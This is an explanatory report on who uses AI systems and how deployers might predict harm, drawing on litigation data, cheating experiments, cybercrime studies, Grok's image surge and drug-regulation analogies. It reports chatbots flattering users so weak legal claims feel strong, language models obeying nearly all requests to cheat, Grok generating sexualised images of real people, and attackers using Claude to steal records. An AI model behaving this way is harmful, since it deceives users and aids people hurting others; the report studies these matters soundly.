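|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements, such as that AI makes life easier | 36% |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How much of an assignment they would let a chatbot write | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 American adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | 10% |
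| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Interest in AI products and services | 0.5% |

The first figure is large partly because national averages smooth out differences between individuals. It is also the least convincing, because a country's literacy score reflects things like how many people have AI-related jobs, which is a poor measure of what an ordinary person there knows. Adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy cuts the estimated effect by about 40%.

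The link is real but modest among individuals. The students chose from a five-point scale that ran from not using the chatbot at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students who got ten more answers right on a 25-question test averaged about half a point lower on that scale.

Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks a joke requires a sense of humour may feel awe when a computer writes one, and so want to use AI. In their last study, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen to use it for tasks that don't.

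People with lower scores also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, which weakens the worry that ignorance leads to blind trust. But the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it.

The kind of knowledge matters too. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable.

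### Wanting it, trying it and depending on it

Only the third study asked what people had actually used, and it turns out to say little about chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed its data one tool at a time. For image generators, website builders, health apps and productivity tools, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI literacy went with 32% lower odds of having used the tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT the odds were only 6% lower, which is consistent with no difference. (With the original paper's control variables, less knowledgeable people did use writing assistants more often, so the result isn't a firm zero.)

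Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also appear to use AI more than most people do. They will pick "never" for an image generator only one time in five, while 65–78% of people picked "never" for each of the less familiar tools. The researchers screened out people who failed an attention check at the start, but that would not catch everyone who lost interest later.

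However, ChatGPT users tend to have more education and higher incomes. In early 2025, according to the Pew Research Center, 18% of Americans with no more than a high-school education had used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those with a postgraduate degree. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities Among Workers*, found that Danish workers who used ChatGPT were already earning more than other workers before it came out. Better-educated Americans are also more likely to ask chatbots about their health.

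Both patterns can be true because people need an occasion to use AI as well as the desire to use it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people who know a lot about AI and 1,000 who know little.

| | Know a lot | Know little |
|---|---|---|
| Have work or study that a chatbot could help with | 600 | 300 |
| Of those, take it up | 360 (60%) | 240 (80%) |
| Of those, act on its answers without checking | 36 (10%) | 96 (40%) |

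The less knowledgeable people are keener, but fewer of them have a reason to start, so they make up only 40% of users. They still make up 73% of the people who rely on the chatbot without checking its answers. A deployer who looked only at who signs up would see advantageous selection, even though most of the risk comes from a group that rarely signs up.

The last row matters most, but there is very little evidence about it. The closest evidence is the students' answers, but the students were describing what they would do with a hypothetical offer.

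### Feeling more certain

Some people check AI's answers less when they know less about the subject, and using AI may also make them less aware of how little they know. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

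The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, but when people used ChatGPT that pattern disappeared and nearly everyone was overconfident. People who rated their own AI literacy *higher* judged their performance less accurately. Self-rated literacy is closer to confidence about AI than to what Tully and colleagues' knowledge tests measure, so the two results don't conflict. The finding suggests that a deployer can't identify the users who need protection by asking people how well they understand AI.

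### People who go to court without a lawyer

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the American federal courts, where anyone can sue without a lawyer. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' petitions, involved someone representing themselves. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025. These cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000.

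AI is a likely cause of the rise in self-representation, though the courts have no records of who used it. Shah and Levy ran a sample of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, through an AI-text detector. It flagged 1 of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Self-representation rose mostly in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights claims, and hardly at all in fields like patents.

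In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared other cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, since a new court rule or a backlog would affect both. By 2025, the self-represented share of the other cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the petitions, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. Almost none of the rise had happened by 2023.

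This check is helpful but limited. Prisoners already represented themselves in about 90% of petitions, so their share had little room to rise, whatever the cause. A second comparison supports the AI explanation. Filings did not increase in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form.

### New litigants or old ones with better prose?

A chatbot that makes paperwork easier should attract both people who would have dropped the matter and people who would have hired a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues model both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $20,000 and wins 60% of the time, while people without one win 20% of the time and put in work they value at $4,000.

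| | Smallest claim worth bringing alone | Claim at which a lawyer is worth hiring |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| The chatbot halves the work | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| It also persuades people that they have a 30% chance alone | $6,700 | $60,000 |

In the second row, claims between $10,000 and $20,000 are new uses, and people with claims between $40,000 and $45,000 have given up a lawyer. Both groups gain on average because they judge their chances correctly. In the third row, people misjudge their chances. Someone with an $8,000 claim sues and loses $400 on average, and someone with a $50,000 claim drops the lawyer and ends up $2,000 worse off.

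The court data suggest that most of the extra cases without lawyers would not otherwise have been brought. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall by nearly as much as the number without them rose, although new clients could have replaced some who left. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who can choose whether to go to court. The number of defendants representing themselves, who don't have that choice, fell slightly.

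In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored each complaint for signs of AI, such as very even sentence lengths, and compared those that scored high with the rest. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, 79% of the high-scoring ones came from people who had not appeared in his sample before, compared with 70% of the others. The high-scoring complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others.

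AI users were less experienced and brought cases that failed more often. This looks like adverse selection, but the higher failure rate would also appear if AI made their complaints worse. *The New Pro Se* offers several possible reasons, including that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes a weak claim feel strong, as in the third row of the table. Cohen-Sasson's data can't separate these explanations. The flag also misses people who used AI and then rewrote the text.

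Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Before AI, judges dismissed about 60% of the quickly resolved cases, and afterwards they dismissed 63%. This small change is consistent with judges dismissing AI-written complaints more often. If about 14% of complaints are AI-written and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

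The number of entries in the court's record during the first six months of a case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3 in self-represented cases and by 23% in cases with lawyers. So AI seems to have both brought in new litigants and led everyone to file more.

### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held 912 decisions in late January 2026. By 12 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal-data company Vaquill. Self-represented people accounted for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

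Self-represented people appear in about 17% of federal civil cases but 60% of these decisions. If every decision came from an ordinary federal case, a self-represented case would be about seven times as likely as one with lawyers to end up on the list. The true ratio is probably lower, because far more people go without a lawyer in state courts, which produced about a third of the American decisions according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

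Lack of ability is a weaker explanation for the 587 decisions about lawyers, because a lawyer knows how to look up a case and has a professional duty to do it. Their failure to check is complacency, which expertise doesn't prevent. There were 14 such decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

Like the videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, these counts don't show how often the problem occurs, and they may be growing partly because judges have started to check.

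### Is it bad if more people sue?

Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have a good claim. Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* argues that such people have to represent themselves, and that a chatbot fills the gap. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a plaintiff named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has had some early success in court, calls AI "a game changer".

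This argument can hold even if the success rate is low. Of the self-represented cases that Shah and Levy could classify, under 1% end in an outright win, but about a fifth end in a settlement. Settlements within six months of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Many of the people who settled would have got nothing if they hadn't sued. We don't know how much they received, or how many had weak claims that the other side paid to get rid of.

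The argument is weaker if the help doesn't reach the poor. Zhong, for example, manages software engineers at Google. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42% to 36%, and that AI-flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to come with such a request. Poor people may still be suing more often, since the total grew so much, but better-off people account for more of the growth.

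Weak claims also burden defendants, who have to answer them, and federal courts, which can't add judges without Congress. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating two and a half times as many early record entries per court as before AI. A chatbot that told people plainly when their claim was weak would help them and reduce the burden on defendants and courts.

### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

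These alarming totals don't show that ChatGPT attracts people in crisis. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had the plan for five or six weeks, about 0.15% of adults would have one in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. If each had it for only one week, the figure would be 0.03%, and ChatGPT's users would look five times as likely to be in danger. The comparison therefore depends on how long people had their plans, which the survey didn't measure. It is also inexact because ChatGPT's users are younger than the American adult population and live all over the world, and because many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

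The comparison is even less exact for psychosis. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, several times OpenAI's 0.07%, but most of them will not show signs of it in a conversation in any given week.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody was ill. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change a lot as its methods improve.

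### Lonely people and companion chatbots

In a Gallup study that 404 Media covered in November 2026, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. The study included more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and a third had used AI as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion were not using it to make up for having no friends.

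Lonely people may be drawn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 60% of the lonely ones and 30% of the others start using a companion chatbot. Then 120 of the 360 users are lonely (33%), compared with 80 of the 640 non-users (13%), even though the chatbot has had no effect on loneliness. Now suppose that using it makes 20 of the lonely users no longer lonely. Users are still more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely (28% compared with 13%), so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

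In a 2025 trial, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, so any differences between the groups should come from the chatbot's design or the topic rather than from differences in who chose each one. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

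In the trial's better-known result, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this is again a correlation. They knew how lonely people were at the start and could adjust for it, but a breakup in the second week, for example, may have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Since everybody had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

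### Who needs protecting?

Better-educated people are more likely to have *tried* chatbots, so by that measure the people who try them seem to be lower-risk users. Among people who sue without a lawyer, AI users seem slightly higher-risk, because those whose complaints show signs of AI are newer to the courts and more of their cases fail. It is unknown whether people in crisis who use chatbots are at higher or lower risk than those who don't, and surveys on loneliness don't show who was lonely before they started using chatbots.

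It is also unknown whether the *heaviest* users are the least able to judge the answers. To find out, a deployer could test what people know about a subject before giving them access, then record how often they act on a wrong answer. Charlotin's database includes lawyers who acted on wrong answers, so the deployer should probably test experts too.

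## Does AI assistance draw in people with harmful or dishonest aims?

The clinic manager with an insecure website and most of the drivers, patients and litigants described so far meant no harm, but some people do, or would cheat if it were easy enough. An assistant could make ordinary people behave worse, which is behavioural adaptation, or it could help people who already have bad intentions do things they lacked the skill to do.

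### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per reported point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so a person who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying.

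The researchers randomly assigned people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What people had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Enter each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports | 50% |
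| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

The program did what people asked, so the differences come from the instructions. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. Köbis and colleagues argue that people often stay honest to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that vague instructions let them cheat without that discomfort. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not expected.

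The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. It had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reports instead, so vagueness does seem to matter.

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, however they had to instruct it, and they were about as honest as people in the first experiment who had no choice. They would have been less honest if dishonest people had been especially keen to delegate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes research by Cohn and co-authors that did find this kind of selection. People cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person, and dishonest people preferred the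 machine.

People usually instruct chatbots in words, so Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions for a human and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for models. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they earned more by obeying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. A compliant assistant can therefore increase cheating even if nobody becomes more willing to ask for it. An explicit ban on cheating at the end of each instruction reduced compliance the most. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

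The stakes were tiny, and nobody risked punishment. A larger reward would be more tempting, but someone who asks a chatbot to falsify a tax return risks prosecution and may leave a written record of the request. The researchers also ran a tax experiment in which cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross. On average, people told machines to declare 83% of their income and humans to declare 85%. This small difference could add up to a lot of money across a country.

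### More people who are able to offend

An assistant can also increase the number of capable offenders without changing anyone's intentions. Suppose 10,000 people want to break into companies' computers, but only 100 know how. If an assistant makes another 300 capable, the number of capable offenders quadruples to 400.

Harm need not quadruple when the number of offenders does. If each newcomer does a tenth as much damage as a skilled offender, the newcomers add 30% to the total. If the assistant also lets each skilled offender do 50% more damage, that adds more than the newcomers do.

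Most of the published cases come from AI developers. Anthropic (2025) described a romance-scam bot and services supplying false identities, both powered by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one case, a lone activist attacked European political parties and news organisations and took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. In another, a group that included two Chinese undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations.

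These cases are better evidence that a few people can now do the work of a large team than that unskilled people can do skilled work. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic's account of a group of data thieves is more direct evidence about unskilled people, because the thieves often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

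Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year to March 2026, and 56% in the second half. Skill explained only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the risk score. ITPro reports that the least skilled people used about 16 hacking techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

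This doesn't show that unskilled people do nearly as much damage. The score partly measures the model's contribution, so a novice who relied on the model for everything could score highly without succeeding. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse and acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

The reports also count only people whom Anthropic caught. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that skilled offenders may use other companies' models or open ones to avoid monitoring. If they do, the offenders left on Claude will look less skilled than offenders in general. Anthropic also has reasons to publicise cases that make its models look powerful and its investigators effective, though it says that the cases in its 2026 report are not typical misuse.

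Evidence from the offenders' side is less alarming. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 discussions held on cybercrime forums in the three years after ChatGPT came out. Novices got little from AI and mostly kept using ready-made tools, while people who could already program saved time on routine work. AI made more difference to activities that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts and filling websites with junk articles to earn advertising money.

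Successful criminals may not post about their methods, and these forums aren't representative of governments or organised crime. But Hughes and colleagues argue that people who sell criminal tools would have advertised any real breakthrough. They also checked discussions up to July 2026 and found many more people coding with Claude, though beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results without expertise. The forums are probably a better guide to the typical offender than Anthropic's reports, which are likely more useful for understanding the most serious cases.

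### If one provider refuses, where do its users go?

When a provider starts refusing harmful requests, some people may give up and others may move to a more permissive competitor. Criminologists call the first effect *deterrence* and the second *displacement*. Suppose two providers each have 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom misuse the service, and one provider starts refusing harmful requests.

| What the refused users do | Misusers at the strict provider | Misusers at the lax provider | Share of the lax provider's users | Total misusers |
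|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| All give up | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 30% move | 0 | 1,300 | 1.3% | 1,300 |
| All move | 0 | 2,000 | 2.0% | 2,000 |

Misusers leave the strict provider whether they give up or switch to a lax one, so the strict provider can't tell from its own records which happened. If any switch, the lax provider ends up with a worse mix of users, but total misuse still falls unless they all switch. Refusals can therefore prevent a lot of misuse even when the mix of users at the laxest provider gets worse.

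There is some evidence that people seek out permissive systems. In a study by Köbis and colleagues, people who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Many users of the cybercrime forums say the Chinese company DeepSeek's models have weaker safeguards than American ones.

The mix of users may also keep changing after people have chosen an AI agent. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them. In this model, an agent that increases cooperation at first can eventually make cooperative people less common and reduce demand for itself, so early usage figures could be misleading.

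### Grok's image tools

Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, offers a real-world test. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress real people, mostly women but also some children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, and estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. Some of these were consensual edits that adult performers requested of their own pictures, according to the publication Indicator.

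*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, notes that ChatGPT and Google's image tool, which have stricter safeguards, were far less visibly abused than Grok. This could be because Grok attracted more users who already wanted to make abusive images, or because most of its users only wanted such images after they saw other people making them.

The second explanation probably accounts for much of the surge. Only six of the 20 accounts that made the most requests in CIR's sample had joined X in 2025, so most of these people had not come to X for the new tool. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, as if people were copying each other. The sample is small, though, with 1,625 requests from a single hour.

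On 8 January, X restricted the tool to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Some people may have given up, while others may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which stayed open, or to specialist "nudify" sites. Indicator had also expected the trend to fade by itself.

Paying users could help separate these explanations, because they kept their access until X banned such requests about a week later. If their requests fell quickly too, the trend was fading anyway. If their requests held steady, the restriction probably caused most of the fall in public images.

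Visits to other sites would then help show how many people had moved. According to Indicator, ten leading nudify sites received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, or about 320,000 a day. Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If each image had become a visit to a nudify site, the sites' traffic would have risen by about 60%, which would be easy to see. The rise would be smaller if people made several images per visit. A fall in the sites' traffic during the surge would suggest that Grok had attracted people who already used them. Researchers would also need figures for Grok's app and website, or they would mistake a move to those for deterrence.

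In 2023, one forum user was charging $1 for each fake nude. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, because people will pay for a forbidden image only if they can't easily make it themselves.

### Removing the ability instead of refusing

A company that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor the model's users or withdraw it later. The Chinese company Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

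| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's result by 9.5 percentage points, but they lowered the best result an offender could get from these open models by only 4.8 points, because the offender could use DeepSeek's model instead. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the cuts are consistent with that aim. But the released model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaces, and once a rival publishes a stronger model, Moonshot could release a more dangerous one without breaking this rule.

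It is hard to measure whether the cuts moved any offenders to DeepSeek, because people can run both models on their own computers. Download counts would not help much, since they don't show how people use the models. Investigators would have to record which models attackers used and compare attacks before and after the release.

### Does a little friction stop most misuse?

Some people argue that displacement matters little because most misuse is opportunistic. Someone who would type one sentence to undress a classmate in a photo may not bother to find another site and pay for it. The surge on Grok supports this, since it began when the tool was free and people could copy each other's requests. Users of the cybercrime forums complain that ways around mainstream models' safeguards usually stop working within days, and that the open alternatives are slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues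 conclude that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale.

How much friction helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose there are 950 casual misusers and 50 determined ones, and friction stops only the casual ones. If everyone causes the same harm, friction prevents 95% of it. If each determined person causes 100 times as much harm as a casual one, friction prevents 16%. Fake nudes are probably closer to the first case, although CIR found that a few prolific accounts made a substantial share of the requests. Hacking is probably closer to the second. The activist who attacked European political parties used Claude for a month through access stolen from paying customers, so neither a subscription fee nor an identity check on the account holder would have stopped the activist.

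## How can a deployer predict who will use a system and for what?

The harm from honest mistakes, like the harm from misuse, depends on the mix of users, particularly how many are novices and what they attempt. A deployer has to estimate how many novices there will be and what they will try before launch, when there are no users to observe. The estimate will be rough, but a deployer who doesn't make one is assuming that real users will resemble the people who tested the system.

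### From a list of users to a harm rate

A forecast has six steps.

1. List the groups of people who might use the system and the tasks they might bring, including tasks it isn't meant for.
2. Estimate how often each group's use of the system for each task ends in harm.
3. Estimate what share of real use each combination of group and task will make up.
4. Work out how those shares would change with the price, the marketing and how reliable people think the system is.
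5. Compare each use with what the person would have done without the system.
6. Replace the guesses with data after launch.

Suppose a company is about to launch an assistant for electrical work. It recruits testers through trade associations, so 70% of the tasks in its test panel come from electricians. After the launch, homeowners make up a far larger share of users than they did of the test panel.

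| | Tasks that end in harm | Share of test panel | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| Homeowners doing small jobs, such as replacing a switch | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| Homeowners doing dangerous jobs, such as rewiring a kitchen | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Average harm rate | | 0.57% | 1.53% |

Each average is the sum of the groups' harm rates, each weighted by the group's share. For the panel, that is 0.07 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.57%, and for real use it is 0.03 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.53%. Over 100,000 tasks, the company expects 570 harms and gets 1,530, about 2.7 times as many. The model and each group's harm rate are the same as in the tests, so the whole increase comes from the change in the groups' shares, which is called a composition effect.

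### Which estimate matters most?

To find which wrong share caused the most error, we can correct the shares one at a time and let electricians make up the rest. If the company had known that small jobs would be 50% of use, it would have predicted a harm rate of 0.80%. If it had known that dangerous jobs would be 20%, it would have predicted 1.31%. The share of dangerous jobs therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the error. Even if the assistant were twice as dangerous for electricians, the real harm rate would rise only from 1.53% to 1.56%.

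The 5% harm rate for dangerous jobs matters just as much as their share, and the panel measures it badly. In a panel of 1,000 tasks, only 50 would be dangerous jobs by homeowners, and two or three of those would end in harm. The company could easily see one harm or five, and so estimate the rate at 2% or 10%. Even with the right shares, its forecast would then be anywhere from 0.93% to 2.53%. If it tested 500 dangerous jobs instead, the margin of error would shrink to about two percentage points either way. (An electrician could check the homeowner's plan, so nobody would need to rewire anything.)

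The shares are harder to learn before launch. The company could offer the assistant to a random sample of households and record who uses it and what they ask. It could also look at who already uses online wiring guides. A pilot with volunteers would be less useful, because early adopters often differ from later ones, as they did with seat belts.

### When the price or the advertising changes

The shares also depend on the company's own decisions. The table starts from the 100,000 tasks above and shows two changes it might make.

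| | Electricians' tasks | Homeowners' small jobs | Homeowners' dangerous jobs | Harm rate | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 1.53% | 1,530 |
| The company charges a fee | 27,000 | 25,000 | 18,000 | 1.68% | 1,177 |
| A new version halves every harm rate, and the company advertises it for big jobs | 30,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 1.26% | 1,765 |

The fee puts off people who only want to replace a switch but seems cheap to someone facing an electrician's bill for a whole kitchen, so the harm rate rises even though total harm falls. The new version has the opposite effect. It is twice as safe for everyone, but homeowners bring it three times as many dangerous jobs, and total harm rises by 15%.

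The most uncertain part of the forecast is usually how strongly people respond to a price or an advertisement. A company can measure this by randomly varying the price or the wording between regions. Many companies already do this to increase sales, and would only need to record the kinds of tasks people use the system for as well as the number of sign-ups.

### What would these people have done instead?

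Some of the 1,530 harms would have happened without the assistant, so the company can't use that total alone to decide whether to launch it. Suppose that without the assistant, electricians would cause harm in 0.2% of their tasks and homeowners in 1.5% of small jobs. For dangerous jobs, some homeowners would hire an electrician, with a 1% chance of harm, and the others would do the work alone, with an 8% chance.

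If half of them would otherwise hire an electrician, there would be 1,710 harms without the assistant, so the assistant prevents 180. If three-quarters would, the assistant adds 170. It breaks even at about 63%. The assistant also adds harm when it leads homeowners to work on safe old wiring they would otherwise have left alone.

To predict how many accidents its users will have, the company most needs to know how many dangerous jobs they will attempt and how often those jobs go wrong. To decide whether launching the assistant would do more good than harm, it also needs to know how many of those people would otherwise have called an electrician, which it can't learn by testing the assistant.

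### How regulators predict who will take a medicine

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. To sell a drug without a prescription in the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that people can use it safely without a doctor. The company may need a *self-selection study*, which tests whether people can apply the label to their own health and decide correctly whether to take the drug. It may also need an *actual-use study*, in which people buy the drug and take it at home while researchers record what they do.

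The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends including enough people with poor literacy and, when necessary, recruiting extra people who should not take the drug. The extra recruiting solves the same problem as testing 500 dangerous jobs instead of 50. The FDA does not treat the decision to buy a drug as a reliable measure of whether people think it is suitable for them, because they also consider the price or may be shopping for someone else. It also cautions that people who choose correctly may still use the drug incorrectly.

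Merck's attempts to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin over the counter show why the choice of measure matters. Its last study before a 2007 hearing put more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. About 72% judged correctly whether the drug was suitable for them, according to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, but most of those correct decisions were to turn it down. Of the 662 people who saw one version of the label, 439 correctly decided against the drug and only 34 correctly decided to take it.

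Wolfe told the panel in *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* that 75% of the people who decided to buy the drug were unsuitable for it. He was campaigning against over-the-counter sale, but the figure came from an FDA medical officer's analysis. It covers both versions of the label and concerns decisions to buy, so it doesn't fit the 662 people exactly. If we apply it to them anyway, about 102 people wrongly chose the drug, and the FDA's three suggested measures give very different results.

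| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many people decided correctly? | 473 of 662 | 71% |
| Of those who chose the drug, how many were suitable? | 34 of about 136 | 25% |
| Of those who should not take it, how many declined? | 439 of about 541 | 81% |

The 25% is closest to what a deployer needs to know about its users, because the people who choose the drug are the ones who will take it. Reporting only the 71% would be much like the mistake made by the company with too many electricians in its panel.

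The panel voted 10–2 against approval, with one abstention. This was the third time since 2000 that Merck had failed to persuade the FDA's advisers. One of the two supporters, Thomas Pickering, argued that statins are very safe and that many people who need them go without. For those people, the alternative to choosing a statin imperfectly in a shop is no treatment. But Wolfe pointed out that some buyers already had a better treatment. Among people with heart disease, diabetes or a past stroke who were already taking prescription cholesterol drugs, half of those who wanted lovastatin said they would switch to it, and for most of them it would have been weaker than their current drug.

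An actual-use study can still make a product look better than it would in ordinary use. The Hospitalist reports that many participants in an earlier lovastatin study relied on a doctor's advice to choose correctly, and that most of the advisers did not expect ordinary shoppers to consult doctors that much.

### Software that checks the buyer

A more recent trial replaced the label with software. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024) reports that 1,196 people entered their medical history, medicines, cholesterol and blood pressure into a web application. The application told them whether they could take a low dose of the statin rosuvastatin or should ask a doctor. Clinicians who had not seen its answers then interviewed them. The two assessments agreed in 90.7% of cases at the start and 98.1% after six months of treatment,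 during which participants went through a shorter check before every reorder.

The trial's results are impressive, but they are better evidence about the software than about future buyers. The participants' median age was 63, and only 4.1% (about 49 people) had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024). Someone who expects an interview with a clinician may also answer more honestly than a customer at home. AstraZeneca, which makes rosuvastatin, paid for the study.

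In December 2024, the FDA finalised a rule that lets a company propose requiring such a check, for example a questionnaire, when a label can't give buyers all the information they need (FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use*, 2024). The rule took effect in May 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025), but in late November 2026 the FDA still listed no approved drug that used it. A questionnaire checks only the person who fills it in, and someone else may take the drug. The FDA warns people not to take such a drug just because a relative bought it (FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*).

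### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Self-selection studies suit narrow products, such as the electrical assistant, better than general ones. A drug has a short list of approved uses, and researchers can write down in advance who should not take it, as when lovastatin's label could exclude women under 55. A label for a general chatbot could not list everything a person might ask it.

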